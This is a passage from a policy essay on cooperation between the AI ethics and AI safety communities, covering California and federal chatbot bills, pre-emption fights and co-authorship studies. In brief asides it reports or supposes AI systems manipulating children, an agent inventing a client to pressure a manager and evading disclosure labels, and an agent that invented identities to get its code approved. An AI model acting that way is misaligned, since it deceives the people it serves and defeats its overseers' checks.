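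The opposition had more money. CCIA (2025), a trade association for computer and communications companies, led a coalition letter calling the bill's definitions vague and its requirements unclear. The American Innovators Network, a start-up coalition led by the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, had spent over $50,000 in three months on digital ads about Californian politics, including more than two dozen ads attacking AB 1064. According to figures collected by Lima-Strong, four industry groups spent a total of roughly $500,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2025, while Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California together spent $95,500. These sums include lobbying on other bills, so they show the imbalance in resources better than the amount spent on AB 1064.

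Newsom vetoed AB 1064, the bill the broader coalition backed, within hours of signing SB 243. Many of the coalition's members had withdrawn their support for SB 243.

### Adam's Law

In the next attempt, early in 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI proposed a ballot measure to regulate chatbots. They stopped after child-safety advocates, civil society groups and technology policy organisations criticised both the measure and the decision to bypass the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) recounts this history and describes SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill as building on the halted measure's framework. The clearest case of joint drafting in these campaigns was thus between a child-safety group and a company that parents were suing, not between the ethics and safety communities.

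SB 1119 restored much of what campaigners had lost. The version the committee considered in July 2026 required risk assessments and annual independent audits. TechNet, a trade association, protested that legislators had removed audits from SB 243 after hearing from the industry and were now reinstating them. The bill also required operators to prevent their chatbots from discouraging breaks or being "excessively sycophantic" with children. It defined excessive sycophancy as validating a user's wishes, mainly to increase engagement, so strongly that it was likely to impair the user's "autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice".

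That definition comes closer to manipulation as philosophers describe it than anything in SB 243. It was also among the provisions the industry disliked most. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the standard subjective and wanted a list of specific prohibited conduct instead. The American Innovators Network thought its vagueness would invite censorship. Even the committee's staff suggested clarifying it. The complaint about vagueness has some merit, because deciding when praise begins to impair a child's judgement is much harder for a developer than counting how often a chatbot asks a child not to leave.

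Encode and the Children's Advocacy Institute both backed AB 1064, but seven months later, in the spring, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* listed Encode as a supporter and the Institute as an opponent. By July the Institute was willing to support SB 1119 if legislators borrowed from a New York bill based on AB 1064. The Center for AI and Digital Policy supported SB 1119 but wanted it to forbid unpredictable rewards, training on children's conversations, and designs that simulate intimacy or emotional need. Encode also asked for a stronger bill. The committee reported the Center's and Encode's requests separately and did not indicate that the two groups had a common list.

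Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026. Legislators had named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose mother, Maria, spoke at the signing. OpenAI publicly supported the law the same day, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026), while still defending itself against the Raines in court. OpenAI's support could mean that the campaign was strong enough to win over its main target, or that the law was mild enough for the company to accept. The trade associations' resistance in July supports the first interpretation, and the Children's Advocacy Institute's demands support the second.

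SB 1119 changes California's protections for the girl in case A. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) explains that the law replaces SB 243's rules for minors, including the break reminder every three hours. By default, a child may now use a companion chatbot for only one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. Operators must also check users' ages or give everyone the children's protections, which addresses Haworth's objection about companies that claim not to know which users are children. Her objection to the exemptions for video games and smart speakers still applies, because SB 1119 kept the old definition of a companion chatbot.

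California dealt with the safety community's priorities in separate laws. Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) reports that Newsom signed Anthropic-backed laws on the oversight of AI companies the day before he signed Adam's Law. One of them concerns independent organisations that evaluate AI. The two agendas were also in separate laws in 2025, SB 53 and SB 243.

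### The GUARD Act

In Washington the main demand was simpler, a ban on AI companions for everyone under 18. The GUARD Act, which Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would impose that ban, make companies verify users' ages, and create criminal penalties for offering chatbots that engage minors in sexual conversations or urge them to harm themselves. Bereaved parents attended the launch, according to *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025).

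By the following April more than 60 organisations supported the bill, including The Tech Oversight Project (2026), the parent of the Californian group. *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors*, from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, lists among the supporters a national organisation against sexual violence, the National Parents Union and the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian group. The Tech Justice Law Project also welcomed the bill. Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children, praised the sponsors but asked them to strengthen the definition of an AI companion.

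The Senate Judiciary Committee narrowed the bill and approved it by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026. Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that age checks would now apply only to companion chatbots, and that merely offering a chatbot that might talk to a minor about sex would no longer be a crime. The Software and Information Industry Association still wanted the committee to reject the bill.

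Some of the opposition came from people as worried about surveillance as the ethics community is. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that even the narrower bill threatened privacy and free expression, according to The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots* (2026). To protect children from chatbots that exploit their secrets, companies may have to collect identity documents from millions of adults. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, adds in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) that a ban would take the decision away from parents and deprive minors of companions that work as tutors or coaches.

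Encode supported a chatbot bill that competes with the GUARD Act and is based on family accounts that parents manage. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had just introduced it. The committee's *Statements of support* (2026) quotes Encode calling the bill "a smart, bipartisan step forward" that would give parents real tools. Cruz also voted for the GUARD Act, but thought it needed revision.

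The GUARD Act's main achievement so far is the unanimous committee vote. In late June, the bill was still waiting for a vote of the full Senate. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that another Senate committee later approved four proposals on children's online safety, some of them covering chatbots, setting up a conflict with a House package that several senators had called "toothless". In mid-November, senators still hoped to attach online safety legislation to the annual defence bill, according to Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*.

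### Who took part from each community?

The table gives positions from committee records and public statements. A dash means that these do not record a position.

| Group | SB 243 | AB 1064 | SB 1119 | GUARD Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | Supported, then withdrew | Sponsored | Supported | – |
| Tech Oversight | Supported, then withdrew | Supported | – | Supported |
| Encode | – | Supported | Supported, wanted it stronger | Supported a separate bill |
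| Center for AI and Digital Policy | – | Supported | Supported, wanted changes | – |
| Tech Justice Law Project | – | Supported | – | Welcomed |
| Children's Advocacy Institute | – | Supported | Opposed, then supported if amended | – |
| TechNet | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed unless amended | – |

The best evidence of cooperation between the two communities is that Encode and the Center for AI and Digital Policy both supported AB 1064 in 2025 and SB 1119 in 2026. This repeated co-signing could lead to sustained joint work, but these records don't show the two groups drafting together or agreeing on which amendments they would refuse.

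Encode and the Center for AI and Digital Policy are also unusually easy partners. Encode already works on both communities' issues. The Center has long been willing to work alongside the safety community, and Marc Rotenberg, then its president, signed the 2023 pause letter. Their cooperation is weak evidence of whether groups that distrust each other would work together.

DAIR, whose founder helped write the reply to that letter, does not appear in the official lists of supporters for AB 1064 in August 2025 or SB 1119 in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, and the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against addictive technology, are also missing from both lists. Their absence proves little, because a group can help without registering. Encode was not on the August list but joined the public campaign for AB 1064 ten days later. Still, if these campaigns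 had reconciled the safety community with its sharpest critics, one would expect some of those critics to be listed.

### Was it manipulation or the children?

Campaigners did talk about manipulation. Garcia told senators that her son had spent his last months "being manipulated and sexually groomed by chatbots", as K-12 Dive reports. The GUARD Act refers to chatbots that "manipulate emotions" and exploit the developmental vulnerabilities of minors, according to The Western Journal's *Congress Moves to Protect Children from the Dangers of AI Chatbots*. Even an opponent, K. J. Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, proposed "curbs on manipulative design" as an alternative to banning companions. Since both sides of the legislative fight used the word, it did little to unite either of them.

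Three facts suggest that concern for children mattered more than concern about manipulation. First, AB 1064 attracted most of its supporters after its sponsors had cut the explicit clause on manipulation, though publicity about Adam Raine's death and the approaching votes would have drawn supporters anyway. Second, the coalitions included organisations with no obvious interest in AI manipulation of adults, such as a Los Angeles school district and the Family Research Council. Third, the strongest protections apply only to minors. Oakland Privacy, a local civil liberties group, asked legislators to extend SB 1119 to all users, but the law's main duties still concern children. Adults get these protections only if a chatbot's operator applies them to everyone to avoid checking ages.

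A similar campaign for adults would be a better test. If Encode, the Tech Justice Law Project and the pediatricians' allies all joined a campaign to protect adults from guilt-tripping chatbots, or voters from tailored lies, manipulation would deserve more of the credit for uniting them. None of these bills provides that test. SB 243 comes closest because it also covered adults, but the groups that stopped supporting it objected to its weakness, not its scope.

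State officials have gone further than the campaigners here. In December 2025, attorneys general from 42 states wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Character Technologies. In the passages that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, they called sycophantic and delusional outputs "dark patterns", a consumer-law term for designs that undermine a person's choices, and objected to "manipulating users to increase retention". They did not limit this complaint to children. They wanted companies to test models for such outputs before release and to recall products they could not fix. The letter combines a consumer-protection argument with the safety community's practice of testing early. It resembles a policy that both communities could support, although neither of them wrote the letter.

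### International appeals

The best-known international appeals list manipulation as one danger among many. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on prohibitions for AI by the end of 2026. It lists the "large-scale manipulation of individuals" among the risks, along with engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and human rights violations. The organisers' examples of possible red lines did not include a general ban on manipulation. The closest was a ban on systems that make people think they are dealing with a human, a form of deception that both communities have opposed for years.

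More than 200 prominent people signed the call, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI who now warn of catastrophe, and Mary Robinson, a former UN human rights commissioner. Robinson and Ressa share the ethics community's interest in rights and disinformation, but neither is an AI ethics researcher. Two of the three organising bodies, the French Center for AI Safety and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, belong to the safety community. The call therefore shows that people with different concerns will co-sign a text that mentions manipulation, but it provides little evidence that the ethics community helped draft it.

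A month later, the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Its introduction mentions economic obsolescence, loss of freedom and dignity, and extinction, but not manipulation. Hinton and Bengio signed this statement too. Other signatories included the Duke of Sussex and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. A campaign can evidently attract a politically broad group of signatories without citing manipulation as a risk.

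The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 combined the two agendas. It kept the demand to prohibit superintelligence for now and added a demand to test chatbots and companion apps for dangers such as emotional manipulation before their release. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, helped to organise it. The institute, a safety organisation, had widened its programme since the pause letter. But signing the declaration does not oblige anyone to work on all its demands, and a supporter may care only about children's chatbots or only about superintelligence.

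### A common opponent in Washington

The two communities cooperated most naturally when defending their own laws. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. This displacement of state law by federal law is called pre-emption. The technology industry argued that companies could not follow fifty different sets of rules.

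The federal proposal to block state AI laws threatened nearly everyone who wanted to regulate AI. Child-safety groups would have lost the chance to pass chatbot bills, AI safety groups would have lost state rules on the most advanced models, and AI ethics groups would have lost Colorado's law against discrimination by algorithms. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, testified against the proposal in Congress, and Encode and the Future of Life Institute campaigned against it. When California's AB 1064 passed the Assembly that June, Common Sense Media called the federal plan "irresponsible and indefensible" and urged California to lead.

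On 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. No campaign for a rule on manipulation has had comparable success in Congress. The opponents didn't have to agree on a theory of harm or a policy of their own, because they only needed to block the provision. Republican governors concerned about states' rights and many state attorneys general also wanted it removed, so the communities can't claim all the credit. The dispute continued after the vote, and two weeks later Common Sense Media was still warning that politicians in Washington wanted to "tie states' hands".

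In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of those laws but keep state child-safety protections. That exemption would spare Adam's Law and similar bills, but not Colorado's discrimination law or California's rules for advanced models. Child-safety groups would then have much less reason to campaign alongside the groups defending those two laws.

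## Do other issues unite the communities better?

The fight over state AI laws brought the two communities together without a shared view of manipulation, so another issue might unite them better. One way to find an alternative is to look at where their research already overlaps. But people who study the same problem can still want different laws, so any alternative also has to pass the five tests for a bridge issue. Those tests came from asking when people can support the same policy for different reasons.

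### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often researchers from the two fields work together. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, including the largest in machine learning. They kept the 6,442 papers, by 20,690 authors, that matched at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model judged relevant.

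They then scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the total number of safety and ethics keywords it matched. A score of 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything in between meant mixed. Only 609 papers, or 9.5 per cent, were mixed. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers.

Finally, they drew a network of authors with at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together. Of these collaborations, 83.1 per cent stayed within one field.

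Some collaborations would stay within a field even if nobody cared about fields, so the figure needs a baseline. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of collaborations involving a safety researcher were with another safety researcher, and that the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2 per cent. Together, the three percentages imply that of every 1,000 collaborations, about 469 were between two safety researchers, 362 between two ethics researchers and 169 across the divide. Safety researchers therefore made up about 55 per cent of the partners in these collaborations. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, the share within a field would have been roughly

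0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505,

or about half. The real figure is far higher, so the separation is not an accident of numbers.

The 83.1 per cent figure may still overstate the divide. Just over half of the authors with at least two papers were mixed. The published percentages fit together exactly if the calculation has only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each to one side. Either way, the figure could hide much of the work done by the people most likely to cross between the fields.

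Their claim that the connections are fragile needs similar care. In the abstract they published in July 2026, Roytburg and Miller attribute more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields to 5 per cent of papers, but their results table gives figures for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lay on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety to ethics, but the figure was still 86.4 per cent when the researchers shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. Most research networks depend on a few prolific people for their connections, and this one does so only slightly more than chance would predict. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other in five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels.

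Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. They recommend joint conference tracks, review panels drawn from both fields, and shared benchmarks that would require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly. The conference that published their work exists to bring safety and ethics together, yet its calls for papers tend to put them in separate tracks.

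### Four ways to treat the other field

Co-authorship can't show how a paper uses the other field's ideas. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers and had a language model score almost all of them from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measures how seriously a paper considers the other field's positions, and integration measures how far it brings that field's concerns and methods into its own work. Combining high and low scores on the two scales gives four modes.

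| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| High engagement | Radical confrontation: 32 papers | Critical bridging: 59 papers |
| Low engagement | Disengagement: 3,373 papers (95.4%) | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 papers |

Confrontational papers reject the other field's way of seeing the problem. One ethics paper, for instance, argues that there is no need to fear a system will work too well until it works at all. Papers in the compartmentalised coexistence category use both fields' ideas without challenging either. The critical bridging papers include the proposals by Prunkl and Whittlestone and by Stix and Maas.

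Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, and safety papers were nearly twice as likely to be classed as critical bridging. This fits Häggström's impression that calls for the other side to leave the debate came mostly from ethicists, but only 26 ethics papers and six safety papers were confrontational.

A paper on racial bias in mortgage lending, or on the inner workings of a language model, has little reason to discuss the other field, so the 95.4 per cent does not mean that nearly everyone is hostile or even indifferent to it.

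The figure also depends on how a language model classified the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked all 172 papers that the model initially placed in the three rare modes, but only 100 of the roughly 3,400 it classified as disengaged. If the model missed a serious discussion of the other field in 2 per cent of that group, about 67 papers would be missing from the rare modes, more than the total number of critical bridging papers they found. Their scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed their scores where they were convinced, so the check was not fully independent.

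### What both fields study

The two fields overlap most directly on value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values. Among critical bridging papers, 31 per cent covered moal reasoning and 25 per cent covered reward modelling, in which a system learns its goals from people's preferences. Among disengaged papers, each figure was about 10 per cent. But confrontational papers covered these topics at least as often as bridging papers, at 31 and 38 per cent. Bridging papers use safety methods to examine whose values a system should follow, while confrontational papers question whether contested values can be combined into a single target. Value alignment is therefore a good subject for a joint seminar, but it doesn't give legislators a proposal to vote on.

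Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also highlight seven risks that both fields study: models that nobody can interpret, badly specified requirements, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, secrecy about data, systems that encounter conditions unlike their training data, and malicious use. Manipulation is not on the list, and it has no category of its own among the 116 detailed risks in the appendix, either in the first version or in the one from October 2026. Related papers fall into several categories, including emotional dependency with 17 papers, impersonation with 12 and sycophancy with five, compared with 843 for bias in automated decisions.

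The way they built the list may explain part of this. They drew up separate sets of risks for ethics and safety, putting emotional dependency and impersonation in the ethics set and sycophancy in the safety set. It is hard to recognise a problem as shared when the two fields study it under different names.

For a new analysis in the October version, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model read the 163 papers in the rare modes and label the risks and remedies central to each. "AI manipulation of human autonomy" appeared in 20 per cent of critical bridging papers, compared with 15 per cent each for independent auditing and concentration of power. That is 12 papers against nine, too small a difference to rank the issues. Across all three rare modes, the percentages work out at about 25 papers on manipulation, 25 on concentration of power and 20 on auditing. So although manipulation is a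 minor subject in each field's ordinary research, people who take up the other field discuss it about as often as the other leading issues. Nobody checked the labels against human judgement.

Both sets of results probably understate current interest in manipulation. The papers date from 2025 or earlier, so they cannot cover the events that drew campaigners to companion chatbots in 2026. Annotators gave each paper at most three broad risk categories, which hides manipulation in papers where it was a lesser concern. The collection may also miss arguments on the online forums where safety researchers develop many of their ideas.

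A shared research topic is a poor guide to what people will campaign for together. Groups from both communities helped defeat federal pre-emption without a joint body of research to support them. Both fields study how systems behave on unfamiliar data, but that hasn't led them to campaign together on it.

### Five issues, five tests

Four other issues are plausible alternatives to manipulation as common ground: independent audits with incident reporting, disclosure that a speaker is a bot, autonomous weapons, and concentration of power. The table gives a judgement on each test and the main reason for it.

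| Issue | Both see a harm | Same concrete policy | Survives different reasons | Both accept the evidence | Displaces little |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Yes | Partly: on children's chatbots, but not yet on adults or agents | Doubtful: an exemption for workplace systems could split them | Mostly on persuasion, less on lasting harm | Doubtful: AB 1064 lost its rules on biometrics |
| Audits and incident reporting | Yes: companies can hide failures | Yes: outside access and a duty to report | Yes, if the law covers both discrimination and dangerous abilities | Mostly: both doubt that current tests prove enough | Yes: each side can look for the harms it cares about |
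| Bot disclosure | Yes, though seldom the worst harm for either | Yes: tell people when they are dealing with AI | Yes | Partly: disclosure may not protect people | Yes: the rule is simple |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes: a treaty requiring human control | Mostly: they may disagree about what counts as control | Partly: armies keep much of it secret | Partly: diplomacy needs specialist staff |
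| Concentration of power | Yes | No: some remedies conflict | No | Partly: the worst outcomes are predictions | Doubtful: the subject has no clear limits |

Manipulation is weaker as common ground on policy, because the two communities have backed the same rules mainly where children are involved. The other issues have different weaknesses.

### Audits and incident reporting

An outside auditor with access to a company's systems might discover that its hiring software rejects disabled applicants, or that its newest agent lies to supervisors. A researcher can care about one of these findings without caring about the other. Both communities already have large literatures on auditing. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's appendix, internal and external audits appear 153 times under the ethics heading, and risk assessments and audits appear 150 times under the safety heading.

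People from both communities have also drafted proposals together on this issue, which they have not clearly done in the chatbot campaigns. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite, has 34 authors, including Alondra Nelson, who has asked in *Science* on whose terms AI safety is defined, Rumman Chowdhury, who audits algorithms for bias, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, legal protection for outsiders who look for flaws in good faith, and a shared way to send reports to every affected company.

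The European Union's AI Act defines "serious incident" in a way that suits both communities. The term covers deaths, serious disruptions of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination. Developers of the most capable models must already report such incidents. Providers of high-risk systems, including hiring software, will have a similar duty once the postponed parts of the Act apply.

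But most laws serve only one community. New York City requires independent bias audits of hiring software but doesn't cover loss of control, while California's SB 53 requires reports of critical safety incidents but doesn't cover bias. A legislator could break up a coalition by offering either kind of law instead of a joint one, so the partners would have to agree beforehand that a bill must cover both kinds of failure.

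Some shared doubts about evidence help unite the communities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote ethics researchers who complain that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure. They also quote safety researchers who found that a method for detecting whether a model believes a statement may instead detect whether the sentence contains a "not". In both cases, the concern is that a test measures something other than what its users think. An auditor who relied on such tests could give a dangerous product a clean report, so both communities have reason to help write the auditing standards.

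The two communities agree on oversight, but few ethics researchers have so far taken up the safety community's work on it. Public oversight came up in 13 of the 38 critical bridging papers from the safety field but in only one of the 21 from ethics. Seven of the 26 ethics papers that confronted the safety field discussed it. An ethics researcher may support audits and still suspect that safety organisations want auditors who overlook discrimination.

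Audits do better than manipulation on these tests, but the tests measure only whether the two communities can work together, not whether anyone else will care. Parents have testified to senators about what a chatbot said to their child, and a clause on auditors' access seems unlikely to move the public in the same way.

### Saying that a speaker is a bot

Both communities have wanted labels for AI for years, and even the pause letter and the DAIR statement both supported watermarking. Article 50 of the AI Act now requires companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

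People with different motives can support a rule like this because it is simple. An ethics researcher may want it to protect consumers and a safety researcher to protect supervisors, and the same wording works for both. It is also easy to campaign for, since nobody has to agree on how to measure persuasion or draw up a list of forbidden emotional appeals.

Disclosing that a system is an AI leaves much of the harm in place. The girl in case A knows that her companion is a chatbot, and it can still make her feel guilty for going to bed. The voters in the three-country election experiments knew that an AI would try to persuade them, and many changed their minds anyway. The pensioner in case B would learn from a label that software had written to her, but not that the story about her pension was false.

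Disclosure would help more in case C, where the manager believes a furious client is waiting. If every message from the agent carried a label, the client would stop being convincing. But an agent willing to invent a client may also be willing to leave off the label. The rule works in this case only if the developer attaches the label in a way the agent can't switch off, and an agent with access to an ordinary email account may get around even that.

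### Autonomous weapons

Both communities worry about weapons that choose and attack people without human control, but for different reasons. Ethics researchers object to reducing people to data that mark them as targets, and expect targeting errors to harm some groups more than others. Safety researchers fear that states will race to hand decisions to machines, and that fighting will escalate too fast for anyone to stop it.

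Joint work on autonomous weapons began before the quarrel over the pause letter. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist prominent in AI safety, made *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of small armed drones. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition led by human rights groups, showed it to diplomats in Geneva. Human rights campaigners are a different group from AI ethics researchers, but Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, belongs to an academic committee in the coalition. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for further talks on autonomous weapons.

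The communities could probably support the same treaty, but they might disagree about what human control means. Suppose an officer has 20 seconds to approve each target a system proposes. A safety researcher worried about runaway escalation might accept this if the officer can shut the system down. An ethics researcher might reply that nobody can judge in 20 seconds whether a stranger should be killed, and that the approval only gives the army someone to blame.

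Evidence about autonomous weapons is also hard to get, because armies rarely publish their mistakes. Resistance from states is an even larger obstacle. A chatbot company wants customers and can be sued by them, whereas a state that believes its enemies are building autonomous weapons has a strong reason to refuse a ban. A ban would also do nothing for the teenager or the manager, so a campaign on weapons could complement one on manipulation but not replace it.

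### Concentration of power

The power of technology companies at first looks like one of the most promising issues for uniting the communities. Both the pause letter and the DAIR statement objected to technology executives having so much power. A campaigner could argue that most AI harms stem from that power, since a company with less of it could not take people's data so freely or risk everyone's future.

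However, the communities tend to fear different kinds of power. Among the categories Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew from ethics research, the closest to this issue is companies capturing regulation, with 75 papers. The closest in safety research is AI-assisted political destabilisation and coups, with 20. Antitrust laws would address corporate power but do little to stop a general from replacing disloyal soldiers with AI.

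Some remedies even conflict. Open models, which anyone can download and change, reduce dependence on a few companies. One of the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote calls them "likely essential" protection against a company changing its strategy. But open models also give malicious users a model that no company can withdraw. Licensing would let a regulator stop a reckless developer, and an open letter listed by the Future of Life Institute recommends it for both present harms and later threats. But it could favour companies that can afford to comply. An ethics group might want to spread the technology more widely while a safety group wanted to restrict it.

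The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 is the closest thing to a joint effort. According to the entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy, the Future of Life Institute led the drafting, which included a meeting in New Orleans in January, and a section on concentration of power demands "No AI Monopolies". Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* lists a teachers' union, the consumer group Public Citizen and conservative media figures among the signatories. The coalition is broad, but the signatories it names are not AI ethics researchers. The slogan also leaves open whether a government should break up large companies, publish their models or license them, and Stix and Maas warned against mistaking this kind of vague principle for a policy.

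### What if cooperation helps only one side?

An ethics advocate may object to all of these alliances. Suppose a small group that audits welfare software agrees to support a bill at the invitation of a well-funded safety organisation. The safety organisation can then tell legislators that defenders of the poor share its concerns. During negotiations, the bill loses its requirement to audit welfare software but keeps its tests for loss of control. The small group has lent its reputation to a law that does nothing for the people the group represents.

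Conversely, an ethics group could use public fear of a catastrophe to pass a law on chatbot labels, then lose interest in the rest of its partner's programme. The danger is perhaps greater for ethics groups because much of their authority comes from speaking with the people whom AI harms. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes attention to affected communities' experience as distinctive of AI ethics. A treaty or technical standard that experts draft among themselves can easily leave those communities out.

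Research papers give the objection some support. About 40 per cent of safety papers mention AI ethics, but most do so only in passing. Papers in all three rare modes were more likely than disengaged papers to name discrimination and related harms as a risk (42 to 50 per cent against 35 per cent), but less likely to work on methods for reducing unfairness (18 to 25 per cent against 30 per cent). These individual differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the papers come from both fields. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if authors found it easier to adopt an ethical concern than to do the related work.

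Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour bridging the two communities, concede that they may underestimate the value of radical confrontation where bridging would "dilute meaningful AI governance". They also accept that some disagreements reflect legitimate differences in values, and do not want cooperation to turn these into a false consensus.

A group can use confrontation to expose a weak premise or to show a partner what it will not give up. When child-safety groups abandoned SB 243, they lost their influence over the bill's final form, but legislators restored independent audits in SB 1119 the following year. The groups' refusal may have helped, although the lawsuits and publicity in the intervening months make it hard to know.

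Some disputes should also become easier to settle. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that much of the disagreement was about how capable AI can become, rather than about moral values. The claim that AI doesn't work well enough to escape control became harder to defend after an agent at AISI invented identities to get its code approved. But it is still fair to say that many products companies sell to employers and police forces don't work well. Researchers could test claims like these one system at a time, and neither community would have to give up its principles.

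Cooperation can also be limited to particular policies, as Stix and Maas proposed. Two groups might agree to support a specific audit bill until the end of a legislative session, and to withdraw together if it stops covering either discrimination or loss of control. Each would publish its own reasons and remain free to criticise the other on everything else. A safety organisation could then cite its partner's support for the bill, but could not claim that its partner supports the safety organisation's views on extinction.

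This protects the small welfare group better than a general declaration of unity would. The group keeps its own voice, and legislators can't trade away its clause without losing both supporters. It doesn't remove the difference in resources. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave funding out of their study but ask whether some funders reward confrontation more than bridging the communities. Funding can also discourage confrontation. If the safety organisation pays half of the welfare group's salaries, the group may not dare to use its right to withdraw.
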